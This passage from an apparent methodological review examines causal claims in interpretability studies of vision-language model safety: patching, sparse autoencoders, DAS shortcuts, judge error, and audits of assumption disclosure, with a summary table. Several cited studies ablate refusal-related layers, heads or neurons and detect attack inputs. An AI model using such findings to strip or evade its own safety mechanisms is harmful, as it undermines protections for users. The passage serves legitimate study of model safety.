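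That number depends on scaling. The remaining part has length less than 1, so using it without rescaling weakens the patch. Rescaled to length 1, it is about (0, 0.89, 0.45), and patching along it gives 5, so h₃ passes the check after all. But (1, 1, 0) also passes, because removing its ignored part leaves the same vector. The check therefore can't distinguish the genuine direction from the misleading one in this network, which supports the broader doubt about the check. In GPT-2, the comparison with the whole FFN is more convincing evidence than this check.

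Wu and colleagues also note that the trained FFN direction changed GPT-2's actual choice of name in only 4.2% of cases, which they consider a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues anticipated this objection, arguing that several parts of a model often share a task, so a part that accounts for half the preference matters even if it can't reverse the choice alone.

Liu and Chen planted pathways that DAS could use as shortcuts. For pathways that pushed individual neurons out of range, 81% to 100% of DAS's successes on the "he" or "she" task depended mainly on the planted pathway. On the "is" or "are" task, where the natural signal was stronger, the share was at most 7% in GPT-2 but 47% to 76% in Qwen2.5-7B.

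How often unmodified models have such shortcuts is less clear. Liu and Chen barred DAS from using the direction it would normally find and the site's main direction of variation. In Pythia-6.9B, none of the 2,232 remaining successes relied heavily on out-of-range neurons, but in Qwen2.5-7B, 49 of 154 successes on the "is" or "are" task did. They call these 49 only candidate shortcuts, because nobody knows the true mechanism in an unmodified model.

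Neither CARE nor SSU-Bench trains a direction to produce the desired output, which is the most dangerous step. In SSU-Bench, patching the whole state also starts to work at about the same layer as adding the direction. In GPT-2, by contrast, replacing the whole FFN activation did not reproduce the trained direction's effect.

### Recovering the variable in the claim

Researchers may misname a direction even when the model does use it. Causal representation learning studies when hidden variables can be recovered from data, and Joshi and colleagues apply it to language model activations.

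Suppose some activations reflect both how harmful a request is and how much written text the image contains. An autoencoder, a network that compresses activations and rebuilds them, could store these as two separate numbers, or it could store their sum and difference. Each pair can be calculated from the other, so both versions rebuild the activations equally well. We therefore can't conclude from low reconstruction error that one of the stored numbers measures how harmful the request is.

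Sparse autoencoders are trained to use few active features, which narrows the possible solutions but doesn't guarantee the right one. Lin and Liu cite tests by Leask and colleagues (2025), in which about a third of the features in a larger sparse autoencoder were missing from a smaller one. If both had found the model's own basic features, their features should have matched more closely.

More varied data can solve the problem. Joshi and colleagues describe sparse shift autoencoders, which learn from pairs of inputs that differ in an unknown number of concepts. If the pairs vary enough in which concepts change, the method provably recovers those concepts, apart from their order and scale. If sentiment and topic always change together, it recovers only a mixture of the two.

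CARE's data have this weakness, because harm and written text often change together in its images. SSU-Bench's matched pairs mostly avoid it, but "unsafe" always coincided with the answer "No" until Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues inverted the instruction.

How precisely a method must recover a variable depends on how the variable will be used. According to Joshi and colleagues, a classifier needs only a representation in which a linear boundary still separates the classes. Steering needs the right group of dimensions, and editing individual facts needs each variable separately. A monitor can therefore work well with a direction that mixes harm with other variables, but editing along that direction would change those variables too.

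The guarantees assume that definite concepts generated the data, but nobody has a list of the true concepts inside a language model. Joshi and colleagues therefore define concepts relative to the available tests. For example, a magnetised iron filing looks and weighs the same as an ordinary one, so telling them apart requires a test with a magnet.

### A score that stands in for harm

Most of the studies measure harm with an automatic judge or a search for refusal phrases. If a judge's error rates are the same with and without the ablation, its errors only shrink the measured effect. Suppose it flags 90% of harmful answers and 10% of harmless ones. If an ablation raises the true rate of harmful answers from 30% to 50%, the measured rate rises from 34% to 50%, or 16 points instead of 20.

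Errors that change with the edit are worse, because they can make the measured rate change when the true rate hasn't. Suppose the true rate stays at 30%, but the damaged model writes such strange answers that the judge now wrongly flags 30% of the harmless ones. The measured rate then rises from 34% to 48%. Researchers therefore need to check the judge on answers from both the edited and unedited models. *Self-Aware Safety Augmentation* is especially prone to this error because it judges answers by searching for refusal phrases.

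How large a patch's effect appears also depends on the scale used. The same patch of the trained FFN direction in GPT-2 looks important on one scale, at 46.7%, and negligible on another, at 4.2%. In an extreme case given by Wu and colleagues, a patch lowers the probability of the right name from 50.5% to 50.25%. Its lead over the wrong name halves, but the right name is still the more likely one.

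### Effects on inputs outside the test

An average effect depends on the mix of inputs. If an edit prevents 30 harmful answers per 100 attacks of one type and none for another type, its average effect is 24 points when 80% of attacks are of the first type. If attackers switch and only 20% are, the effect falls to 6 points, even though nothing inside the model has changed.

Edits can also have side effects that appear only in certain contexts. Grant and colleagues extend their small network with a third class, C, and a number that represents the context. After the edit that activates the hidden unit, the network still chooses A when the context number is below 0.75, but chooses C when it is above. Without the edit, the network chooses C only when the number exceeds 1.25. A researcher who tested only low values would see only the change from B to A.

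Theories of transportability give conditions for predicting when causal effects will carry over to new settings. Joshi and colleagues recommend applying them before editing a model, because earlier edits often stopped working on rephrased prompts. Among the VLM studies, SSU-Bench has the most direct evidence on this point, from its tests on MSSBench.

### Asking authors to state their assumptions

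Lin and Liu want papers that make causal claims to disclose the assumptions behind them, as economists do. The abstract should say whether the claim is causal and name the strategy behind it. The main text should list the assumptions in a numbered section and explain how the conclusions change if they fail. It should also test or stress each core assumption, or say what finding would count against it. Lin and Liu also list typical assumptions for each method.

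| Method | What papers usually report | What they also need to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | Change in output scores | The chosen parts include every causal route; the patch activates no dormant route; the score reflects the behaviour |
| Sparse autoencoders | Change in behaviour when a feature is active | The features are the model's own, complete and indivisible, with one concept each |
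| Causal abstraction, including DAS | Agreement with a proposed algorithm | The match survives interventions; training found a real match and not an accident |
| Probing with ablation | Effect of the ablation | The concept sits in a few neurons or a small subspace; the ablation removes all of it; the behaviour reflects it |

They object that papers present the middle column as if it established the last one. Similarly, Fu and colleagues treat the success of CARE's repair as confirmation that they located the right layers.

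Lin and Liu audited ten interpretability papers, including a search of the main texts, and found none with a section dedicated to identification assumptions. Six papers discussed assumptions partially and four not at all. In a second audit, two people independently coded 30 papers and again found no dedicated section.

The second result is much weaker than it looks because the coders saw only each paper's title, abstract, research area, venue and year, and an abstract rarely shows which sections a paper contains. The coders also agreed poorly on whether a paper disclosed assumptions, with a kappa of 0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Lin and Liu counted 19 or 26 of the 30 papers as using a success measure in place of stated assumptions, depending on how they resolved the disagreements. The smaller audit is better evidence that sections are missing, though it had a single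 coder and a hand-picked sample. Lin and Liu acknowledge these limits and don't present the counts as estimates for the whole field.

Lin and Liu say reviewers should look for real tests, not just a completed checklist, so that required sections don't become boilerplate. For example, Rohekar and colleagues stated the assumptions behind LVLM-Interpret's graphs in detail, but the yellow-shirt example doesn't test whether they hold for LLaVA. SSU-Bench is stronger mainly because it includes so many controls.

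### The cases side by side

The strongest claims in the table apply to the models and inputs that each study tested.

| Case and unit | Evidence | Intervention | Assumptions stated or implied | Assumptions tested | Strongest claim licensed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect: layer states | Association | None for the detector | Refusal-word scores indicate a harmful request | Several attack sets; partly matched formats | The scores help to predict which inputs are attacks |
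| CARE diagnosis: layers and FFNs | Intervention | Bypass layers or FFNs; make attention uniform | Blocking does no general damage; the judge still works | Different depths; no check of ordinary abilities | Safe answers depend more on these layers than on others |
| CARE repair: directions in FFNs | Intervention | Remove directions and add a benign term | The directions are specific to attacks | "Random" version; other depths; ordinary benchmarks | The edit reduces harmful answers, at some cost to usefulness |
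| SSU-Bench: token states and one direction | Intervention | Swap states between matched inputs; block attention; steer | Pairs differ only in the hazard; the verdict reflects the model's judgement | Random tokens and directions; reverse patches; inverted instruction; new pairs | Correct verdicts travel from the evidence through later text to the final token |
| *Self-Aware Safety Augmentation*: attention heads | Intervention | Switch off top-ranked heads | A missing refusal phrase means a harmful answer | Subtraction of heads that matter for benign inputs; no random heads | Without these heads, many refusal phrases disappear |
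| Shi and colleagues: FFN neurons | Intervention | Switch off or train neurons | Activation size indicates relevance to safety | Random neurons; mathematics and visual tests | The group supports safe answers without being vital to the other tested abilities |
| Li, Zhang and colleagues: single neurons | Intervention | Replace values with averages on harmless inputs | The average resembles a normal harmless state | Control neurons; perplexity; a second dataset | These neurons support refusal of harmful text |
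| LVLM-Interpret: image and text tokens | Association, plus causal assumptions | None reported for the LLaVA graph | Causal Markov, faithfulness, linear effects, Gaussian noise | None on LLaVA | Attention fits a class of possible graphs over the tokens |
| Méloux and colleagues: circuits in tiny networks | Exhaustive search with interventions | Delete the rest of the network; swap neuron states | A perfect match on every input makes an explanation valid | Every candidate circuit | A circuit can be sufficient without being the only one |
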